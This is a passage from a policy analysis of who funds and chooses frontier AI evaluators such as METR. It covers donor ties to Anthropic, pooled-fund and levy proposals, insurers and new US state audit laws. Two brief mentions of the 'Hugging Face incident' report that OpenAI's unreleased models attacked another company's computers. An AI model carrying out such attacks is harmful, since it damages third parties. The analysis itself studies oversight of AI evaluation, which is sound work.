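More donations wouldn't solve the problem of access. Before labs began admitting embedded evaluators, Barnes thought their willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for work that needs few people, such as commenting on a lab's testing plan or having one METR employee observe the lab's processes. The labs have since become more willing, but they can still change their minds, and donors can't make them continue to provide access.

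### How a donation could lead back to a lab

Critics of METR argue that its donations aren't independent of the labs either. The argument goes like this:

1. A wealthy person buys shares in a lab while it is young.
2. The same person funds a foundation, perhaps by giving it the shares.
3. The foundation supports evaluators, directly or through another organisation.
4. Staff move between the lab, the foundation and the evaluator, so many of them know one another.
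5. The evaluator therefore has a reason to avoid harming the lab, because a fall in the lab's value would hurt its donors and friends.

The fifth step is a claim about motives, and it doesn't follow automatically from the first four, which describe connections anyone can check.

Bak-Coleman, who also criticised the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, published a graph of these connections in November 2026. It links AI companies, billionaires, charities and the Forum's members, which now number twelve. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which funds METR, and then co-founded Guidelight, a Forum member. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating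 officer of METR who was a founding adviser to Transluce.

The graph is good evidence that the field is closely connected, but some links matter more than others. Dattani's roles connect two evaluators, which might make them reluctant to criticise each other but doesn't tie either to a lab. Bak-Coleman notes that the graph isn't exhaustive and that he relied heavily on AI to make it. Like the earlier map of who funds evaluations, it shows which connections exist but not how large they are. A patient researcher could probably link almost any two organisations in such a small field.

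Gyges makes a more specific case against METR, with a funding argument that centres on Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's main funders invested in Anthropic, and it once supported the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (Fortune, 2025). Several prominent METR employees also used to work at Open Philanthropy.

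Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient Giving, but alleges that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects everyone understood that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

In the essay, Gyges objects more to METR's personal ties to the labs than to its funding. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Accounting rules would probably bar an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. Replacing all of METR's donors would not change these ties or Anthropic's power to dismiss METR.

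### Which donors hold shares in a lab

The evidence for the first three steps is patchy.

| Funder | Known tie to a lab | Known funding of METR |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Led Anthropic's first announced funding round, in 2021; current holding not public | $204,000 recommended in 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Its co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in the same round and used to run Google; current holdings unclear | METR names it as a donor; amount not public |
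| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Early investors in Anthropic; gave their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 | METR doesn't name them or their foundations; Gyges alleges $10 million through RAND |
| Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden | They pool money from donors whose holdings aren't public | METR names both; amounts not public |
| UK AI Security Institute and European AI Office | None known | METR names both; amounts not public |

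METR receives money from at least two sources connected with early investors in Anthropic. The grant Tallinn recommended was tiny compared with METR's budget, and the size of Schmidt Sciences' donation is unknown. Tallinn and Schmidt invested in 2021 and may have since sold their shares.

Moskovitz and Tuna are harder to assess. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that they had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) quotes a New York Times article that dates the transfer to early 2025. The couple's spokesman said they didn't want to profit personally from selling the stock, but he declined to name the nonprofit.

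In September 2026, Bass (2026) claimed on social media that the couple's Anthropic shares were in their Good Ventures Foundation, were worth more than $7.7 billion and made up most of its portfolio. Public tax records don't confirm this, because the latest return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. The foundation already had $7.9 billion in assets then. If those assets haven't changed much and Bass is right about the shares, Anthropic would make up about half of the portfolio, and the foundation would still have billions left if Anthropic failed. METR's tax return doesn't support Bass's further claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll.

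The alleged $10 million from RAND also remains unconfirmed. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which collects data from tax returns, lists a $10.5 million grant to RAND, but this may not be the same money. The page gives the foundation's total assets as $5.86 billion, which matches the return for the year to June 2023, so the grant seems to date from when METR's staff still worked at the Alignment Research Center. It was also for general support, with no record that it was earmarked for METR. A later grant may well exist. METR's list of donors doesn't rule that out, since it ends by thanking "many others".

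Owning some shares in a lab will soon be too common to disqualify a donor. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a foundation may come to own a few through an index fund without choosing them. An evaluator therefore needs to ask donors how much of their wealth depends on a lab, and compare that with how much of its own income depends on each donor.

### A donor's influence compared with a fee

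A donor's shares in a lab could change a finding only if the donor knew about the finding, wanted it softened and could do something about it. The evaluator would also have to expect the donor to act, or at least worry that they might.

A lab that pays its evaluator usually knows about a finding before publication, because it answers the evaluator's questions and reads the draft. A donor normally finds out when everyone else does. It can still punish the evaluator at the next grant round, but by then the report is public. A donor could hear earlier through friendships between its staff and the evaluator's.

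Donors' motives are less obvious. If a report cut the share price by 5%, a $5 billion stake would lose $250 million, many times what METR spends in a year. A selfish shareholder would have a strong motive to prevent such a report. Moskovitz and Tuna have given up the personal profit, though the nonprofit that holds the shares would still have less to give away. Moskovitz has also publicly criticised Anthropic, telling The New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's relations with the wider safety movement have also worsened.

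Many of METR's donors presumably give because they worry about AI, and those who think it is moving too fast may even prefer a harsh report, so METR could have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Bass makes this accusation as well as the opposite one, that METR needs Anthropic to prosper. The two motives would mostly favor different conclusions, but a report that a lab's models are alarmingly powerful and that the lab is handling them responsibly could serve both. METR's November reports on Anthropic, which found rapid progress but low risk, partly fit this pattern, though their criticism of Anthropic's public risk report fits it much less well.

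The earlier model can also be applied to donors. In the lab's case, an adverse report put $3 million of future business at risk, at an expected cost of $1.2 million. Suppose a donor is likely to give the evaluator the same $3 million. If there is a 30% chance that the donor would want a finding softened, and a 20% chance that such a donor would stop giving if it wasn't, an adverse report has an expected cost of $180,000, well below the $500,000 expected cost of being caught softening the finding. If the donor were likely to give $10 million, the expected cost of an adverse report would be $600,000, and the evaluator would have a financial reason to soften the finding.

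These percentages are guesses, but the comparison shows why the number of donors matters. If an evaluator has one dominant donor, it can face more pressure than its refusal of fees suggests. With twenty similar donors, it can risk displeasing any of them. METR says it relies on a wide range of donors, but without amounts, outsiders can't tell whether one of them provides 5% of its income or 50%.

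An evaluator could also lose income because a donor becomes poorer, even if the donor doesn't want to influence it. Suppose a donor provides 20% of an evaluator's income, holds half its assets in one lab's shares, and gives in proportion to its wealth. A report that lowers the share price by 5% would then cost the evaluator 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of its income. For METR in 2024, that would have been about $68,000. If the shares lost 80% of their value, the evaluator would lose 8% of its income, which is unpleasant but survivable. The risk is greater if several donors hold the same shares. If all the evaluator's donors had half their wealth in that lab, the same crash would reduce its income by 40%.

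Indirect exposure through donors is probably much weaker than direct dependence on a lab's fees. No published evidence shows that a donor with lab shares has changed a METR finding, or tried to. METR has also criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice. But the $10 million example shows that the exposure isn't always negligible, and METR's can't be shown to be negligible without the missing amounts.

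### Why the appearance of independence matters

Bak-Coleman's main concern is whether the public can trust evaluators, which doesn't depend on proof that a donor influenced anyone. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded charities that funded the oil industry's inspectors. He also links to the case of Philip Morris, the tobacco company that funded a foundation for a smoke-free world. The tobacco comparison goes too far, because Philip Morris itself paid for the foundation, whereas METR's donors include investors who bought a minority of a lab's shares. The oil comparison is closer, and most people would at least want to know how much the investors owned.

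An evaluation is useful only if it persuades someone who didn't already agree with it. If METR reports that Anthropic's models pose little risk, a reader who has heard that Anthropic's investors fund METR may ignore the report, even if it is accurate. If METR reports a serious danger, a reader who thinks its donors profit from fear may ignore that too. Curi found that critics were already singling out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. An agency or a court can't rely much on an evaluator whose reports each side dismisses when it dislikes the findings.

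A partial remedy would be for METR to apply its "reasonable person" test to donors as well as staff, by asking large donors what stakes they hold in each lab and publishing the answers next to the amounts they give. Some donors would object to the loss of privacy, and METR might lose a few of them. It could exempt small gifts, which have little influence on it. Moskovitz and Tuna could help by naming the nonprofit that holds their shares and stating whether it funds any evaluators.

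## Paying evaluators through someone other than the lab

Under the lab-pays model, the lab provides the money, chooses the evaluator, and negotiates the terms, such as what the evaluator may see and publish. Donations replace only the money. METR's donors pay its staff, but they can't give METR access to a lab or stop the lab from redacting METR's reports. Other arrangements transfer more of the lab's power to someone else.

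| Arrangement | Who provides the money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-pays model | The lab | The lab | The lab and the evaluator, by contract |
| Donations | Donors | The lab, by granting access | The lab and the evaluator, by contract |
| Pooled fund | Several labs | The fund | The fund, as far as the labs agree |
| Levy with assignment | Labs, by law | A regulator | The regulator |
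| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | The government | The government, or the lab if access is voluntary |
| Insurer | The insurer, out of the lab's premiums | The insurer | The insurer and the lab, in the policy |

### Why choosing matters more than paying

In the earlier example, an adverse report cost the evaluator $1.2 million on average because it cut the chance of being rehired from 90% to 50%. If a fund paid the same fee but the lab still picked the evaluator, the cost would still be $1.2 million. If instead the lab paid but a regulator picked one of five evaluators at random for each job, every evaluator would have a 20% chance of getting the next job regardless of what it had reported, so an adverse report would cost it nothing. Gujarat's pollution audits now work roughly this way.

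Labs may refuse to give up all choice, and some of their objections to a particular evaluator will be reasonable. As a compromise, the lab could reject one of the five evaluators before the draw. If the lab rejects an evaluator half the time after an adverse report, that evaluator's chance of the next job falls from 25% to 12.5%. With $3 million of business at stake, the adverse report costs the evaluator an expected $375,000, less than the $500,000 expected cost of softening it. If the lab could reject two of the five, the adverse report would also cost $500,000, and the evaluator would no longer be financially better off reporting honestly.

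The terms of the evaluation also matter. Even an evaluator that a regulator chooses at random will miss a lot if the lab can limit testing to five days.

### Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025) is the most specific plan for a pooled fund. It proposes that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and donors could add to it.

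A company that spends $20 billion would contribute $10 million, and one that spends $100 billion would contribute $50 million. Spending at the top companies was roughly in that range when Koivula and Tlaie wrote. They chose a percentage so that the fund would grow with the industry, which has since grown a great deal. The table applies their rate to the 2026 spending plans that Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

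| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | 0.05% of the total | 0.05% if half is for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $110 million | $55 million |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | $103 million | $51 million |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $85 million | $43 million |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $73 million | $36 million |
| All four | About $740 billion | $370 million | $185 million |

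The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to a 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, so the plan would have raised at most $205 million that year. The third column overstates what the plan would raise because the totals include spending on things like Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. The one-half in the last column is only an illustration. The companies would have to agree on what counts as general-purpose AI, and each would have a reason to define it narrowly.

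Capital spending is also an awkward basis for charging labs because it misses the computing power they rent. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of theirs from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which own the data centres and record the capital spending. A fund that followed the plan literally would collect more from those companies than from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the labs it most needs to assess. Charging for all spending on computing power, owned or rented, would fix this, as long as the fund didn't charge both the owner and the renter for the same machines.

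Even $185 million would pay for 370 evaluators for a year, if each cost $500,000 including computing. That is a lot for a field in which Brundage and colleagues counted perhaps a few hundred specialists in all. The fund would probably run short of qualified people before it ran short of money, so it might have to spend its first years training them.

The fund should also pay for tokens. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Even if a fund paid the evaluators, the lab under investigation could still supply credits as a favour. If the fund bought the tokens at list price, the lab would be paid and the evaluator wouldn't owe it anything. The investigation also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack, and changing who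 pays wouldn't solve that problem.

### Who would control the fund

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They point to the AI Safety Fund, a smaller research fund that the Meridian Institute ran at first. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That is probably the quickest start, but it would let the labs write the fund's rules before anyone else had a say.

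Contributors could influence the fund without choosing evaluators themselves. They might ask for eligibility rules that favour large consultancies, a list of approved methods that leaves out the most revealing tests, or seats on the board. They might also threaten to stop contributing. In the table above, Amazon supplies 30% of the money, twice the 15% that is the looser of accounting's two benchmarks for dependence on one client, so the fund would depend on Amazon much as a small evaluator depends on a lab.

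A pooled fund could make evaluators worse off by leaving them dependent on a single payer. An evaluator with four lab clients can lose one and survive, but if the fund replaces all four, an evaluator it drops loses all its income from evaluations. The fund therefore needs stronger protection from the labs than any single evaluator does. It would help if labs couldn't withdraw their contributions for five years, and if the fund held enough in reserve to cover a year or two without its biggest contributor. The fund could also publish its reasons for dropping an evaluator.

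Antitrust law is another difficulty, since the contributors compete with one another. They could use a joint fund to shut out an evaluator they all find too strict, or to share information about forthcoming models. An independent administrator reduces this risk, which is partly why Koivula and Tlaie want one. It would also help if the administrator kept each lab's data from the others and the labs had no vote on individual assignments. A compulsory levy would avoid part of the problem, because the labs wouldn't need to agree among themselves on what to pay.

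The plan includes rotation, a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. It also calls for sufficient access, but a fund can't grant access to a lab on its own. Unless each contributing lab commits in advance to admit whichever evaluator the fund selects, it can still turn that evaluator away and so keep most of its power to choose who evaluates it.

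Koivula and Tlaie were inspired by the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. This precedent is encouraging because companies created the association themselves, before the law made inspections routine. But an exploding boiler destroys its owner's factory, so the owner wants a strict inspector. A lab bears much less of the harm if its model helps someone attack a hospital's computers.

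### Anthropic's stated preference

Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding to paying its evaluators itself. When it announced the Accenture agreement, Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

This is a useful admission from a lab, but Anthropic could do more than wait. It expects to invest $200 million or more a year in evaluation capacity, which is more than the four companies together would pay in the last column of the table. Anthropic could put part of that money into a fund with an independent board and let the board choose Anthropic's evaluators. With only one contributor, the fund would still depend on Anthropic, but Anthropic would no longer choose its own evaluators, and other labs could join the fund. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach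 to evaluators would create meaningful oversight at all, and giving up the choice of evaluator would be a better answer than stating a preference.

### A levy and a public body that assigns evaluators

The idea that government should support independent evaluators predates the current agreements. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report from the US federal agency NTIA, records concerns that companies could capture the auditors they hire. NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditing, and this support could include help with access.

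The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and serve as a neutral party that assigns auditors to audits. Labs would no longer pay or choose their auditors directly. However, the fees would be opt-in, and labs would have less reason to opt in the more they had to hide. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem, but it would need a law.

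Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in their proposal that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They therefore want private auditors to do the technical work under government oversight. This is a reasonable division of labour, but the clearinghouse would be exposed to the same influence. An administration that wanted to protect one lab or punish another could try to influence which auditors the clearinghouse assigns.

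Random assignment would limit that danger, because nobody could pick a lenient auditor for a friend. But it needs enough eligible evaluators, and each specialism in AI has only a few. If every evaluator has a 30% chance of a disqualifying tie to a given lab, such as a recent job there or a large contract, a pool of five qualified evaluators has only a 3% chance of leaving fewer than two to draw from. With three, the chance is 22%. For biological risks, where few outside organisations have the expertise, a regulator might have to assign the same evaluator every time.

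Assignments would also have to last long enough for the evaluator to learn the lab's systems. A regulator could assign evaluators to two-year terms and stagger them, so that each lab always has a newer team working alongside one that already knows its systems. The newer team could check the older team's judgements before the older team left.

### Government evaluators

A government institute with its own budget doesn't need the lab's money. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year, very roughly $90 million. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources, according to Brundage and colleagues. At 2026 levels, a 0.05% levy on half of the four companies' capital spending would raise about twice the British institute's budget.

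Government funding means these institutes don't depend on labs for revenue, but they still depend on them for access, because they have mostly tested models with the labs' consent. Governments also have interests of their own. A ministry may use a lab's models, hope that the lab will build data centres in the country, or regard the lab as an asset in competition with China. Brundage and colleagues found that governments rarely publish their assessments and that even the British institute, the most open, shares only a limited amount, so the public may never see an honest warning that an institute gives its government.

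The EU has gone further in taking the choice of evaluator away from labs. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint experts to evaluate it, who must be independent of AI providers. Stan reported that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026. Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

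When the Commission uses this power, the lab doesn't choose the evaluator, pay for the work or decide whether to allow it. But the power is meant for investigations, when a lab's own information isn't enough or there are signs of a serious risk. Sixty experts, most of whom presumably have other jobs, couldn't test every new model in depth.

For routine evaluations, the EU relies on its code of practice, which generally leaves labs to find their own evaluators. The code requires labs to give external evaluators free access to test the models, according to Fortune (2026). Making this in-kind support a duty gives an evaluator less reason to feel grateful for it, and the lab can't as easily withdraw it after a harsh report. The lab can still choose a different evaluator next time. The code also exempts labs that can't find a qualified assessor, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the duty to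 use them. Meta and the Chinese labs hadn't signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January.

### Who pays under American law

American states have passed several laws on AI audits in 2026, but none of them takes the choice of auditor away from the lab.

| Law | Does it require an audit? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The lab | The lab |
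| California SB 813 | No | The lab, if it wants an audit | The lab may pay market rates |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The lab, from the register | The lab may pay, unless the tie would impair the auditor's independence |
| Virginia HB 797 | No, it orders a study of licensing | Undecided | Undecided |

Illinois was the first state to require audits. The governor signed the law in July, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for audits. Each developer must retain an independent third party, which makes the lab-pays model compulsory. This helps a little, because a lab that dislikes a report can no longer go without an auditor the following year. But it can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and the law will give it more auditors to choose from.

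Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest labs it is far less. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The risk of a fine is therefore unlikely to deter a developer that strongly wants a friendly auditor. The supply of auditors is another problem. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presented the objection that the law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. The profession has until 2028 to form.

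California's governor signed two laws on 9 September, StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for state-recognized auditors, called "independent verification organizations". An earlier version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators dropped the commission in August. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed its removal but still thought a California-specific framework was premature.

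The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets the company under assessment pay its auditor at "reasonable market rates". It bans contingent payment and requires the agency to consider whether an auditor keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. The law doesn't limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one lab, but the agency could probably add a limit when it writes its criteria. Recognised auditors must report changes in their funding each year, which would give the agency some of the information it needed to enforce a limit.

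Audits are voluntary under SB 813, but the bill gives companies a reason to get one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This also gives companies a reason to look for an auditor who is easy to satisfy. A court could counter that by asking how the company chose its auditor and whether it had consulted others first.

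AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an AI audit for compliance with California law must register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't seek or negotiate a job with a company while they take part in its audit. Earlier drafts would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before accepting one, but under the final law they can apply as soon as the audit ends. The law also bars audits by anyone whose financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That might cover an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one lab, but SB 813 allows labs to pay their evaluators, so the agency, and perhaps the courts, will have to decide when payment impairs independence.

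Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In December, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on a proposal to place independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. If the California bill advances, its clauses on who appoints and pays the auditors will deserve as much attention as those on access.

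Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model that many of these laws draw on. Government sets the safety outcomes, licensed private organisations compete to verify them, and companies opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. Competition should keep prices down and encourage better methods. But if labs choose their own verifiers, competition also gives them more chances to find a favourable opinion, as Skreta and Veldkamp's model of rating agencies predicts. Competition would be safer if verifiers competed for a regulator's approval and the regulator then assigned the work.

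Congress hasn't passed an audit requirement, and September's White House accord is voluntary. One draft federal framework would require audits twice a year by state-licensed auditors with no direct business relationship to the developer, according to Airia, a software vendor. Someone other than the lab would have to pay the auditor if audit fees count as a business relationship, but labs could still pay if the ban covers only other business. Federal law could also override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that Anthropic's leaked draft bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

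### Insurers

An insurer that covers a lab's losses wants to know how likely they are, because it loses money if an evaluator understates the risk. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues think funding by insurers deserves particular attention, along with funding by regulators. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from such funding, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete.

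An insurer's incentive to pay for evaluations extends only to its own losses. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to other people, and its policy pays out at most $500 million. The insurer's expected loss is $5 million a year, while the expected damage to the public is $100 million. If a $2 million evaluation led to fixes that cut the risk by a quarter, it would save the insurer only $1.25 million, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it even though it would prevent $25 million of expected damage.

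The gap is even wider if the policy excludes AI-related harm. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' pending requests for such exclusions, and to require the frontier labs they buy from to carry explicit cover for this harm. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers will need clear liability laws, since a lab won't buy much cover against damage it would never have to pay for. Even so, no insurer could pay for the worst disasters that frontier evaluators study, and an insurer has no financial reason to care about harm beyond what would bankrupt it.

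Insurers also have to win customers. If only half a dozen labs buy this kind of insurance, each may supply a large part of the premiums, and an insurer that demands strict evaluations could lose a lab to a rival. Insurers could avoid this by agreeing on a common minimum evaluation, but they would then face antitrust questions. Because an insurer wants the findings for its own pricing, it has little reason to publish them. A law that gave a regulator a copy would make the findings more useful to the public.

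### Business customers and investors

A bank that buys an AI system wants to know whether it leaks data, follows instructions and makes costly mistakes. It probably won't pay to find out whether the lab's unreleased models could attack another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident. Customers are therefore much more likely to demand tests of the products they use than scrutiny of what happens inside the lab.

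Customers also tend to leave the cost to one another. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and is worth $10,000 to each of 1,000 customers. Together they would gain $10 million, but none of them would buy it alone, and each would rather let the others pay. Investor-paid credit ratings have the same weakness in Bongaerts's model. Customers usually solve this by insisting that the seller provide a report, which brings back the lab-pays model.

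Brundage, who now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for frontier AI audits, thinks pressure from business customers and insurers could push labs towards outside audits even without a law, according to The Decoder. A large buyer, such as a government that spends heavily on AI, could demand an audit as a condition of purchase, choose the auditor itself and add the cost to the contract. The lab would still pay through a lower profit on the sale, but the auditor would depend on the buyer for its next job. The department that has already decided to buy the system should not appoint the auditor.

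Investors want to know about anything that could lower the value of their shares, including lawsuits, delayed releases and fines. Prospective investors have good reason to want a candid report, but existing shareholders may want that report kept private and a reassuring one published. Earlier research on Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, found a similar bias towards its clients' holdings. Investors also gain when labs move quickly, so a finding that a model is dangerously capable might please them if the danger fell on other people.

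Customers, insurers and investors would each pay for a different part of an evaluation. None of them would have a clear reason to pay for evaluating risks to everyone else, which are largely the risks frontier evaluation exists to assess. This gap is the best argument for funding evaluators through a levy or public money.

### Overseeing the evaluators

A public body could also check the evaluators' work without changing who pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want tiered certificates, so that an organisation could qualify to audit one kind of risk without being expert in all of them.

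The earlier model gives a rough idea of what inspections might achieve. In that model, softening a report remained profitable for the evaluator until the chance of exposure rose from 5% to 12%. Suppose inspectors repeated a random 20% of evaluations, like the back-checks in Gujarat, and noticed half of the softened reports they checked. The chance of exposure would rise to about 14.5%. Even if the lab still paid the evaluator, softening a report would then have an expected cost of $1.45 million, more than the $1.2 million cost of a candid report.

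These inspections need a law or firm contract that requires the lab to keep the version of the model that the evaluator tested, let the inspectors use it and give them the evaluator's notes. Inspectors couldn't rerun a judgement that the risk from a model is low, but they could at least compare the published wording with the drafts. An oversight body also needs a good standard to hold evaluators to, and the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to.

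Registration and inspection also cost money. California's government estimated in 2025 that an early version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors covered that through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000. A large consultancy could easily afford this, but for an evaluator with 15 staff it could mean one fewer researcher. Fees that rise with revenue would be fairer. A levy on labs would be better still, because it wouldn't push small evaluators to seek more lab contracts to pay for their own supervision.

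The people who know enough to inspect AI evaluators mostly work for the evaluators or the labs. A new oversight body would have to recruit from both, and would need the same rules on shares, past jobs and future jobs as the organisations it inspected. AVERI, which could help to set standards, raised its first $7.5 million partly from AI company employees, The Decoder reported. Brundage said these donors wanted more accountability, which may well be true. METR now refuses such donations, and an organisation that judges evaluators should have rules at least as strict as theirs.

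### What has changed since January 2026

In January, Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend any payment model. They wrote that there was little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and that the best one for frontier AI was still unclear. They called for research and for the field to explore alternatives urgently. The group included more than 40 people from evaluators, universities and insurers, who might have struggled to agree on a model anyway. But their caution was justified, because the best evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution audits, where auditors were plentiful and the measurements were simple.

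Eleven months later, new laws have increased demand for evaluators, and two labs have given them better access. How evaluators get paid has changed much less. No pooled fund or levy for frontier evaluations is operating, and nobody assigns evaluators to labs for routine assessments. Under the largest new agreement, Anthropic pays Accenture, an arrangement Anthropic itself considers second best. States have also written payment by labs into law before anyone has tested an alternative. That could make the model harder to replace once auditors have built businesses on it.

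A government or group of labs could try several designs at once. One lab might accept evaluators paid by a pooled fund for two years while another continued to hire its own. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the evaluations from both labs. Two labs are too few to prove much, but the trial would show whether a fund can recruit evaluators, whether labs admit them, and how much the arrangement costs. The table compares the designs on what is known so far.

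| Design | Cost | Speed | Expertise | Access | Remaining conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pays an auditor it chooses from a state register | Falls on the lab, with some public cost for the register | Already possible; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | The profession is new and small | By contract, or by law where audits are compulsory | The lab can reward leniency with the next contract |
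| Voluntary pooled fund | $10 million to $50 million a year per large company in the 2025 plan, more at 2026 spending | Months, if labs agree | Can hire existing specialists | Only if labs promise to admit the fund's choices | Large contributors can steer the fund or leave |
| Compulsory levy with assignment | Falls on labs, plus a regulator's staff | Years, because it needs a law | Few eligible evaluators in each specialism | The law can require it | Political pressure on the regulator; former colleagues at labs |
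| Government institute | £66 million a year in Britain | Fast where one exists, slow elsewhere | Strong on national security, but can't match labs' pay | Mostly by consent; the EU can demand it | The government may also be a customer or promoter of the lab |
| Insurer pays | Comes out of premiums | Slow until insurers offer enough cover | Good at pricing risk, with little history to price from | A condition of the policy | No interest in harm above the policy limit; competition for the lab's business |
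| Customers or investors pay | Small for each, but hard to collect | Fast for a few large buyers | Better on products than on risks inside the lab | Large buyers can bargain for it | Each payer leaves the cost to others and has its own interest in the result |
| Oversight body, added to any of these | $5 million to $10 million a year for a register alone, by California's early estimate | Years | Must recruit from the field it inspects | Needs the right to repeat tests and read drafts | The evaluators or labs may capture it |
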